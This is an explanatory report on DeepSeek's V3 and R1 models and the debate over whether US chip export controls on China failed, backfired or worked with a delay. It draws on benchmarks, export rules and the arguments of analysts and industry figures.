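# What DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models showed about US chip export controls

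## DeepSeek, its two models and the chip rules of 2022 to 2025

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 came close to the performance of the best model then sold by OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT. By then, the United States had spent more than two years trying to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China through export controls. These rules require a licence, often refused, to sell certain chips and chipmaking tools to Chinese buyers. Within days of R1's release, politicians, investors and analysts were arguing over whether DeepSeek's success meant that the controls had failed.

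### The company

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015 to trade by algorithm, using machine learning to find trades. The fund spun off DeepSeek in May 2023 to pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Liang is its chief executive. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from a Washington think tank, attributes much of the lab's skill to its hedge fund origins. High-frequency trading firms compete over billionths of a second, so they run their own data centres and work hard to get more speed out of their hardware. The same skills help in training large AI models. High-Flyer also had money for research and, by mid-2022, more than 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips.

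### What a model needs

A language model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text it produces from a given input. Developers find good values for these numbers through training. In pre-training, the long first stage, they feed the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly adjust the weights so that it predicts the next token better. In post-training, they use a smaller amount of more carefully chosen material to shape skills such as holding a conversation or reasoning through a problem.

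Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. Each answer takes little computation, but a service with hundreds of millions of users needs a great many chips even if its owner never trains another model.

Compute means the processing power that both activities use. Most of it comes from GPUs, chips that perform many simple calculations at once, most of them made by Nvidia. A large training run spreads one model over thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of the chips themselves. The first version of the American rules restricted chips based on both speeds.

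DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so anyone can download these open-weight models, run them on their own machines and modify them. OpenAI kept the weights of its competing model, o1, private and sold access over the internet.

### V3 and R1

DeepSeek (2024) announced V3 on 26 December as a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. All 671 billion parameters still have to be held in memory, but the arithmetic for each token involves about one eighteenth of them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and reported a training cost of under $6 million, a figure that soon circulated widely.

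DeepSeek made R1 by taking the pre-trained version of V3 and training it to reason. OpenAI had introduced the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. o1 writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and does better on hard problems the longer it works. OpenAI did not publish its method, but *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's.

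DeepSeek's researchers began with an experimental version of R1, called R1-Zero. They gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model produced 16 attempts, and each attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and for using the required format. Training then made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The researchers gave the model no examples of good reasoning. During training, its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so for R1 the team added several thousand examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training on general tasks.

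The comparison that drew attention was with o1. These are the scores that Guo and colleagues reported:

| Test | V3 | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, % correct) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, % correct) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software, % solved) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
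| Aider Polyglot (editing code in several languages, % correct) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions, % correct) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming contests, but was somewhat behind on science questions and code editing, and far behind on plain factual recall. V3 is better compared with models that answer without long reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it scored 90.2%, against 74.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic. Claude was clearly better than V3 at repairing software.

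DeepSeek produced these numbers itself, but outside evidence was consistent with them. *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, by the research group Epoch AI, also put R1 on a par with o1 in benchmark performance. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model on 24 January 2025, after the site adjusted for length and formatting. By then OpenAI had announced but not released a stronger successor, o3, so R1 had caught up only with the best model OpenAI sold.

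DeepSeek (2025) charged developers $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* lists the corresponding prices for o1 as $15 and $60, so R1 was about 27 times cheaper for both input and output. Companies can set prices well above or below the cost of computation, so the gap does not measure how much more efficient R1 was.

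DeepSeek also put R1 under a licence that permits commercial use, and released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs, a technique called distillation. By 27 January its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Nvidia's share price fell 17% that day.

### Which chips American law allowed into China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip rules. It issued the first set on 7 October 2022. The rules required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any buyer in China and told officials to review most applications with a presumption of denial, which in practice came close to a ban. They covered Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip of 2020, and the A100's successor, the H100, which was about to reach the market. They also restricted the machines China would need to make comparable chips.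 The US government had already imposed the licence requirement for the A100 and H100 on Nvidia by letter on 26 August 2022. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists company-specific restrictions on AI chips among the office's steps of the preceding months.

The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and link speed. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical to the two barred chips but had slower links, and sold them legally in China for about a year. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on H800s.

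The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route in October 2023. It announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) that it was dropping link speed from the test and extending the licence requirement to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, so that a Chinese firm could not take delivery through a branch abroad. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less processing power than the H800 but fast memory, a combination better suited to inference than to training. The H20 was still legal when R1 came out, but in April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence too.

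| Nvidia chip | Description | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Leading AI chip of 2020 | Until August 2022 |
| H100 | Leading AI chip of 2022 | Never |
| A800 | A100 with slower links | From its launch until October 2023 |
| H800 | H100 with slower links | From its launch until October 2023 |
| H20 | Much less processing power, fast memory | From its launch, after the October 2023 rules, until April 2025 |

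The H100, H800 and H20 all belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, so a report that a company owns "Hopper chips" does not show whether it bought them legally. Legality also depends on the date of purchase. The licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within China, so a company that had bought A100s in 2021 or H800s in early 2023 could go on using them after the rules changed.

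### What the controls were for

Judging whether the controls were effective requires settling what they were meant to achieve, and American officials described that purpose in several ways.

Three weeks before the first chip rules, President Biden's national security adviser said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

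The legal text emphasised military use. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. It said it aimed to limit China's ability to obtain chips or develop AI for purposes contrary to US national security. That wording leaves room for harmless civilian AI, but the licence requirement applied to the whole country, so it covered a private lab such as DeepSeek whether or not anyone could show a link to the army.

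A year later the emphasis had moved towards AI itself. Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023) reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters the goal had always been to limit Chinese access to chips that could "fuel breakthroughs in artificial intelligence", and that the controls were not meant to hold back China's economic growth. The accompanying rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), said that China wanted the chips to develop and deploy advanced models in order to overtake the United States militarily.

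The controls may also aim to limit how many models China can build and how widely it can deploy them. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (2025), Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argued that the controls were always unlikely to stop one company from reaching a given test score. He thought it better to see them as an attempt to deny China a whole computing ecosystem, because the economic and military benefits come from serving a model to millions of people. Ball wrote this a week after R1 appeared, when a defender of the controls had an obvious reason to prefer an aim that R1 had not undermined. But the 2023 rule had already mentioned deployment.

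What R1 shows about the export controls depends heavily on which aim they are judged against. If the purpose was to stop China from building advanced models at all, R1 is strong evidence of failure, though none of these officials promised that much; they spoke of limiting and restricting. If the purpose was to slow China down, R1 has to be compared with what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited access to H100s, which nobody has observed. Judging a limit on quantity requires counts of chips and users, and a benchmark score reveals little about either. The models matter for military use mainly because their weights are public, so the Chinese armed forces can download them like everyone else.

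### The dispute

Commentators on DeepSeek in early 2025 drew three broad conclusions about the export controls. Some held that the controls had failed, or had even backfired by pushing Chinese engineers to do more with less computing power. Others held that the controls were working with a delay. They argued that DeepSeek had trained on chips it could still buy legally in 2023, and that the shortage would begin to hurt as American companies moved to newer and larger stocks of chips. The third view was that the controls were a sound idea but poorly drafted, since the first rules had let Nvidia sell China a chip almost as good as the one they barred. Several analysts held both the second and third views.

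Much of the disagreement is about facts. People dispute how much the models cost once research, failed experiments and hardware are added to the final training run, and whether cheaper models reduce or increase demand for chips. They also dispute which chips DeepSeek owned, whether it obtained all of them legally, and how much the H800's slower links held back its engineers. Chinese lab leaders have spoken publicly about what constrained them, and outside groups have measured how many months Chinese models trail American ones. Another question is whether Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, can replace the supply that the controls cut off.

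## The view that the controls failed or backfired

Two days after Nvidia's shares fell, John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published one of the earliest full arguments against the controls, *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). He wrote that rules designed to slow Chinese AI may be speeding it up. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University made a similar point to the news agency AFP, whose story ran in the Bangkok Post as *DeepSeek's 'Sputnik moment' exposes holes in US chip curbs*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the best-known critic of the controls, told reporters at a trade fair in Taiwan in May 2025 that "the export control was a failure", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Trying to Best Serve Chinese Market Despite US Export Controls* (2025).

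Huang has far more money at stake than the others. Looser rules would let Nvidia compete for the Chinese market, which he put at about $50 billion a year in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025). Brookings discloses general donations from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and says they do not affect its authors' conclusions.

Critics of the controls make three claims, often together. The first is that the controls were futile, because a Chinese company built a near-frontier model anyway. The second is that the scarcity of chips pushed Chinese engineers to invent techniques they would otherwise have missed. The third is that the controls hurt American companies while barely hindering China. Each claim needs different evidence, and accepting one does not require accepting the others.

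### Futility

Ding makes the most careful version of this argument. He said DeepSeek showed that the controls are "ineffective at preventing other countries from developing frontier models", and that history shows a general-purpose technology cannot be contained. The claim about prevention is very hard to deny after R1, and people who favour some controls accept it too. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) opens with the point that chip controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. But the officials behind the controls had not promised to prevent this, so the claim does not settle whether the policy failed.

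The stronger claim that the controls made no useful difference is true only if DeepSeek would have built much the same models at much the same time with free access to Nvidia's best chips. One strong model does not show that, or that a whole country has all the computing power it wants. DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s for V3. A country short of chips can still gather that many for one good team, but supplying dozens of labs and all their users takes many more. Liang had said that his company's problem was chip bans, not money.

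Some critics argue that evasion makes the controls futile. Villasenor pointed to a robust black market in restricted chips and to remote access, which lets Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS told Congress in May 2025 that the controls had "utterly been futile" because loopholes, third countries and subsidiaries let China keep advancing (Export Compliance Daily, *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead*, 2025). Evidence of evasion has grown since. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believes smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

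Evasion makes the controls futile only if it replaces most of the chips China would have bought openly. It is also as good a reason to enforce the rules as to drop them. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, treats it as a reason to enforce them. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, he cites reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and calls for the door to be "slammed shut". Evasion is also hard to reconcile with the argument that scarcity spurred Chinese labs on, since labs that could smuggle or rent all the chips they wanted faced no shortage. Villasenor can consistently make both arguments only if evasion was partial, in which case the controls were having an effect.

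By 2026 Huang was giving other reasons why the controls were futile. In *Jensen Huang*, an interview from April of that year, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether selling chips to China would help it build models that can attack software. Huang said that China already had more than enough computing power for that. He said it had spare electricity, half the world's AI researchers and factories that could make chips on an older process, which he considered roughly equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation. He added that China could make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them.

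This argument holds only if Chinese factories can produce enough chips and extra computing power matters little once a country has passed some threshold. Patel doubted both. He cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States had. He also denied that there was any threshold, because every additional chip helps to train a better model or run more copies of it, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Anthropic had just held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, so that American companies could repair them first. With more chips, he argued, a Chinese lab might have built such a model earlier. Huang answered that the United States should stay ahead, and asked Patel to admit that additional sales benefit American industry. By then they were disputing whether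 the sales were worth the risk, a question that arises only if the controls have some effect.

### Scarcity as a spur to invention

Villasenor's central claim is that American labs with plenty of computing power feel little pressure to use it well, while DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not reach the top by adding more chips. By this account, they therefore put their effort into training methods that richer rivals had less reason to look for. Villasenor also worries that China will one day make leading chips of its own and will then have both the hardware and the efficient methods. Villasenor makes part of this argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost figures proving accurate.

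The controls backfired in this way only if DeepSeek needed the shortage to find its methods, and there is reason to doubt that it did for at least some of them. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND told AFP that V3's training cost was competitive but in line with the historical trend of AI models becoming steadily cheaper to train. V3's mixture-of-experts design is also older than the controls. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trace the idea to 1991 and its use in larger networks to 2017, five years before the first chip rules. Even a company that can buy any chip has to pay for it, so it would want a design that does the same work with less arithmetic. Villasenor's account is more convincing for the methods DeepSeek's engineers used to work around the H800's slower links, a problem that owners of H100s did not have.

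When Stratechery asked Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang whether the restrictions had made DeepSeek's work better, he said there was "no question we spur them", but that he had fully expected China to be there every step of the way. If China would have kept up anyway, the controls may have improved DeepSeek's engineering but did not create its success.

The gains would also have to go mainly to China. But DeepSeek published its methods, and efficient methods also help labs with more chips. Sanderson and colleagues measure such methods by their compute-equivalent gain, which is the computation an older method needs to reach a given performance divided by the computation the new method needs. They roughly estimate a gain of 11 for V3 by comparing it with Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar or lower performance. Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million GPU hours on H100s, while V3 took 2.79 million on H800s. They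 warn that differences in hardware and in other methods complicate the comparison. If the figure is right, and an American lab with ten times DeepSeek's chips adopts all the methods that produced it, both labs can do what once took eleven times their computing power, and the American lab keeps its tenfold advantage.

Some methods may even favour the lab with more chips. Sanderson and colleagues separate advances that help at any scale from those that help mostly in large training runs. When they trained small language models, the first kind together gave a gain of up to 3.5 times, while the second kind made the smallest models worse and only matched the baseline as the models grew. They put mixture of experts in the second group, with its greatest benefits in runs of more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations). The usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token gives about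 3 × 10^24 for V3, so DeepSeek was well placed to benefit, though a lab able to train a larger model could benefit more.

Villasenor's side can reasonably reply that a ratio may be the wrong way to measure the lead. If a model becomes militarily useful or dangerous at some fixed level of ability, then a method that lets a poorer lab reach that level matters, however far ahead the richer lab gets. This seriously limits what chip controls can do. But the limit applies whoever invents the method, and American labs were working on efficiency too, so the argument supports the claim that controls are weak better than the claim that they backfired.

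The hardest claim to establish is that the controls helped China on balance. Even if the chip shortage led Chinese firms to some methods they would not otherwise have developed, those methods would have to be worth more than the missing chips. The Diplomat's *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment* suggests that they might be. It argues that without the controls, Chinese firms might have copied the expensive American approach. Instead they learned to make cheap models that run on modest hardware, which suits rapid adoption across Chinese industry and in poorer countries.

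Ding's academic work supports that idea. Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026) draws on his 2024 book about technology and great powers, which argues that putting a technology to use across an economy matters more than inventing it first. But this theory can also support chip controls if, as Ball argued, their purpose is to limit how widely China can deploy AI. Models that need less computing power allow more use of AI with a limited supply of chips, but whether that is enough depends on how fast demand grows.

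### The cost to American companies

Huang makes the most detailed version of the self-harm argument. When Washington began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion of stock and, by his account, gave up $15 billion of sales. He said that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years. *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025) reported that the share was zero by October. The research firm Bernstein, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*, instead put the share at 66% in 2024 and expected it to fall to about 8% in the coming years.

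Other critics say the rules apply too widely. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), published by the technology policy think tank ITIF, accepts that the government should keep advanced AI from the Chinese military, but calls the loss of the entire Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease".

Huang's case rests more on AI chips being a platform, like an operating system, than on lost revenue. As more Nvidia chips come into use, more programmers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming them, which improves the chips' performance and attracts more customers. He argues that if Chinese programmers have to leave Nvidia's platform, they will build up a rival one, which could spread abroad because China releases so many open-weight models. Huang told Patel that it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek released a model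 on Huawei's chips first. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) similarly argues that depriving China of American chips pushes it to build its own industry.

This counts against the controls only if Chinese customers would probably have stayed with Nvidia had Washington let them. Patel doubted that they would, because Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years and Chinese competitors overtook them anyway. American labs already run their models on several makers' chips, so dependence on one platform may be weaker than Huang believes. Huang replied that computing platforms are hard to replace, unlike a brand of car, which people can change in a day.

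Patel also pointed to an apparent contradiction in Huang's position, which was that Nvidia would beat Huawei because its chips are much better, yet China would do just as well without them. Huang answered that people without a better choice take the one they have. That explains why Huawei sells chips, but it also implies that Chinese labs are working with worse ones. He then said that Nvidia's advantage was easier programming rather than more computing power. But easier programming saves engineers' time, so losing it is also a handicap. Both answers imply that Nvidia's chips are valuable to China, which weakens the claim that withholding them does China little harm.

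A partial test began in December 2025, when the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell approved customers the H200, a stronger Hopper chip than any it could previously send to China, in return for 25% of the proceeds. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* (2026), Nvidia's finance chief said in May that the company had approval to sell but was unsure of earning anything. Huang told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, and he blamed the controls for driving customers away, as eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026) reported. He may be right, in which case the damage has outlasted the ban. But American permission would then no longer be enough to restore the sales, which weakens the case for loosening the rules now.

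### Later defenders, and who has changed their mind

The claim that the controls cannot work for long also has support from researchers who do not sell chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, an MIT study by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), compared the best Nvidia chip available in the United States with the best one the company could export. It used the measure in the American rules, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The chip available in the United States was 23.6 times as powerful with the H20 as the best legal export, and 3.54 times as powerful with the H200.

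Some critics of the controls doubt that export restrictions can preserve a technological lead for long. Their main historical example is Britain, which restricted textile machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution but failed to keep the technology from rivals in the United States and continental Europe. They conclude that investing in new technology is a more promising way to stay ahead, and cite DeepSeek as a case of innovation countering restrictions.

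The example shows that controls can fail over decades, but it is much weaker evidence about the next three to five years, the period many supporters of chip controls care about. Del Sozzo and colleagues accept that the controls make computing power harder and more expensive to get in the short term, and some of their own findings support the case for the controls. They find that the speed of Nvidia's best chips at a common type of AI arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, Nvidia's best chips would be about eleven times as fast after five years, and a buyer held to a fixed level of performance would fall behind by that much unless someone else supplied better chips. They also report that the production capacity of Chinese companies such as Huawei was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and could fall to 2.2% in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with Huang's assurance that China has plenty.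 They add that access to the H200 could increase China's ability to build and deploy advanced models.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) made a different argument, that strict controls might be ineffective and needlessly costly, partly because AI progress had reached a plateau. The plateau claim looked weaker two months later, when Anthropic was withholding Mythos because of what it could do to other people's software. The commercial argument for looser controls doesn't depend on a plateau, but without one it has to outweigh a larger risk.

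Neither Villasenor nor Ding appears to have publicly withdrawn the January 2025 judgement. Huang's position has changed, mostly in tone. In May 2025 he said that the controls had cost Nvidia a lot of revenue "and nothing changed". In November he said that China was going to win the AI race, then revised this to say that China was "nanoseconds behind", according to congressional testimony from FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that supports the controls. By spring 2026 he was saying that giving up the Chinese market had "largely backfired", though perhaps it "made sense at the time".

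In his written testimony of December 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) calls compliance with export rules "essential to protecting national security". He was then answering senators' questions about smuggling and Nvidia's sales to a company suspected of diverting chips, so he had reason to stress compliance, and he could obey the rules without thinking them wise. He still argued that the world should build its AI on American technology. But he also told the senators that the United States should have the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country, a principle he had already put to Patel in April. This suggests he thinks extra computing power matters.

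## The view that the controls work with a delay

Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from late January 2025, is the best-known defence of the view that the controls were working but had yet to take full effect. Amodei was not a neutral judge, because he runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek and would benefit if a Chinese rival had fewer chips. Anthropic would probably also benefit from cheaper chips, and *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that favours the controls, predicted that lifting them would raise the price American companies pay for GPUs. Amodei had called for stricter controls a few weeks before the essay, so R1 did not prompt his position.

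### Amodei's argument

Amodei starts from the observation that more training compute gives steadily better models. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million one solves 40%, and a $100 million one solves 60%. Efficiency also improves every year, as researchers find better model designs and ways to use their hardware. If efficiency doubles, a developer can reach the 40% level for $5 million. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level was falling about fourfold a year.

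Labs also occasionally discover a new kind of training, and early progress with it is cheap. In 2024 this was the reinforcement learning behind o1 and R1, which rewards a model for correct answers. Spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so several companies with a strong pre-trained model could build a good reasoning model. Amodei expected that to end soon, as the leading labs raised their spending on this stage to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. By this account, R1 caught up with o1 so quickly because both were built while large gains from this training were still cheap. Amodei thought V3 was the more impressive engineering.

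He judged V3 to be close in performance to American models 7 to 10 months older and cheaper to train, though by much less than people were suggesting. He mainly compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. On the usual trend, a model of Sonnet's quality should by then have cost a quarter to a third as much to train. He also thought V3 was weaker than Sonnet, by enough to cut the expected cost roughly in half again. A model like V3 could therefore cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet and still be on trend, so DeepSeek's reported figure of under $6 million was on trend at best.

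The fourfold trend and the factor of two are both Amodei's estimates, and only Anthropic knows exactly what Sonnet cost. Without the factor of two, V3 may have been somewhat cheaper than the trend predicts. The result also depends on which model V3 is compared with. Sanderson and colleagues' rough estimate of an elevenfold gain over Llama 3.1, a model only five months older than V3, is far steeper than fourfold a year. But Heim, who unlike Amodei had no model to sell, also placed V3 on the historical trend. V3 can fairly be called a very good result within a familiar pattern of falling costs, but it is less certain that it was an ordinary one.

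Amodei expected labs to want more chips as costs fell, because a smarter model is worth so much that labs put every saving into a larger one. Efficiency gains that all labs share also don't help a poorer lab catch up. On his illustrative curve, a twofold gain takes a lab with $100 million from solving 60% of the coding tasks to about 66%, and a lab with $10 million from 40% to about 46%. The gap stays at 20 points, so the lab with the most chips still leads. FAI compared chips to oil reserves, which it said would have become more valuable if Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times as far on the same tank.

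Amodei therefore expected AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", most likely in 2026 or 2027. He thought that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He wrote that several American companies would certainly have that many chips, but that it was unclear whether China would.

If China did get them, both countries would have such systems. Amodei feared that China might then move ahead, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and already has a large industrial base. If China did not get them, only the United States and its allies would have these systems, at least for a time. They might turn that temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI. He thought only well-enforced export controls could bring about this second outcome.

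He thought DeepSeek's success did not count against the forecast, because the company had never been short of chips on the relevant scale. Press reports credited it with about 50,000 Hopper chips, worth roughly $1 billion, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had. He argued that the controls were not designed to block a few tens of thousands of chips. Buyers can hide $1 billion of purchases, but hiding $10 billion or $100 billion is much harder.

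### Why the effect would come late

One argument for a delay is that Chinese companies could still legally buy the H800 until October 2023. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek what the headlines miss*, therefore called it premature to say that the controls were ineffective. FAI added that American labs had not yet gained a large lead. Nvidia had only just begun to deliver Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, and most orders would not arrive until late 2025. The performance limit in the American rules stays fixed while Nvidia's chips improve, so each new generation widens the gap between what American and Chinese labs can buy.

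Existing stocks of chips hide that difference for a while. A company with older chips can write more efficient software for them, as DeepSeek did, or accept a larger electricity bill. FAI expected these remedies to stop working as the chips aged and needed replacing. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, cited researchers who expected the controls to have their real effect in a couple of years, when Chinese data centres that ran on tens of thousands of pre-restriction chips would be due for an upgrade. Money would not solve the problem. China had just announced a plan to invest a trillion yuan (about $139 billion) in AI, and FAI argued that this made it an especially bad time to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best products.

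Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, where he led policy research, gave a different reason for expecting the shortage to grow. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that every lab wants more computing power for experiments and running its models as well as for training. A reasoning model gives better results when it can make hundreds of attempts at a hard problem and choose the best. OpenAI could move quickly from o1 to o3 because it had far more chips, and Brundage doubted that DeepSeek could do the same.

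Even if China had a model as good as any American one, he argued, the number of copies it could run would still matter, because a country would want to use its best model for medical research, cyber security and homework at the same time, and every copy needs chips. Ball likewise expected later reasoning models to take far more computing power to run than o1 did. DeepSeek's own service gave early evidence for this. The company had trouble serving the millions of people who downloaded its app, and Brundage, in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, thought a shortage of computing power was the likely cause.

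Brundage also disputed the claim that scarcity had helped DeepSeek, arguing that if having fewer chips were an advantage, Washington ought to take chips away from American companies. He accepted that the controls had pushed DeepSeek to find some efficient methods sooner, but said that "imperfect is not the same as counterproductive".

The defenders disagree about whether DeepSeek was already short of chips in 2024. Brundage and FAI thought it was, and both quoted Liang's complaint about chip bans. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than American labs. If he is right, V3 and R1 provide little evidence about how a Chinese lab performs under real scarcity, as one would expect if the controls had yet to take effect. But if DeepSeek was already short of chips, it came close to o1 anyway, which makes it harder to be confident that a worse shortage would hold it back.

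Brundage and Amodei also hoped for different things from the controls. Brundage wanted tighter rules but thought that the United States would never have a monopoly on superhuman AI. In his experience at OpenAI, competitors had matched each advance within months or at most a few years, often much more cheaply, because they could build on published methods. He expected even second place to give China great military and economic power, and thought that only a ruinous war could stop China altogether. He thought the controls could give the United States better models and many more running copies. Amodei hoped that only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful systems. That is a much larger effect to expect from the controls, and it needs stronger evidence.

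### The forecast in 2026

Amodei's forecast runs to the end of 2027, but some of it can already be checked. He expected the chip gap to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres, and at the largest sites it is now very wide. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei built in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much computing equipment those units could cool, and used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were inside.

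Cottier and Bye concluded that about 113,000 Ascend chips were running at Horinger, with the processing power of 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times the central estimate, so even at the top of the range Horinger would have about an eighth of its capacity. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow by about three quarters by early 2028, which would still leave it far behind Colossus 2.

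This is good evidence for the delay argument's claim about quantity. China has plenty of electricity and was willing to demolish villages to make room for the data centres, so a shortage of power or land does not explain the gap. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's weaker and less efficient chips to the export controls.

FAI's prediction that the American lead would compound is less secure. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. But in a longer report, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Huawei would be making many more chips, but each would fall further behind Nvidia's, because Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's advantage in processing power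 per gigabyte of that memory to grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold over the same period.

A comparison of single sites also leaves out much of the computing power that China can use. Cottier and Bye rely on estimates that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million Ascend chips of its two main types by the end of March 2026. China can also use foreign data centres remotely. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article based on a South China Morning Post story, put this remote capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

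If Ascends and rented chips both count, China can already use millions of chips. Amodei did not say which chips he meant, or whether a country or a single developer needed them. But he wrote that several American companies would have the required millions, which suggests he meant single developers. By that standard, the Chinese total is less impressive. Still, the scale of the renting shows that the controls have not cut off foreign supply. FAI had asked Congress in January 2025 to address remote access. The same figures suggest that Chinese demand exceeds what domestic chips can meet, as the defenders predicted.

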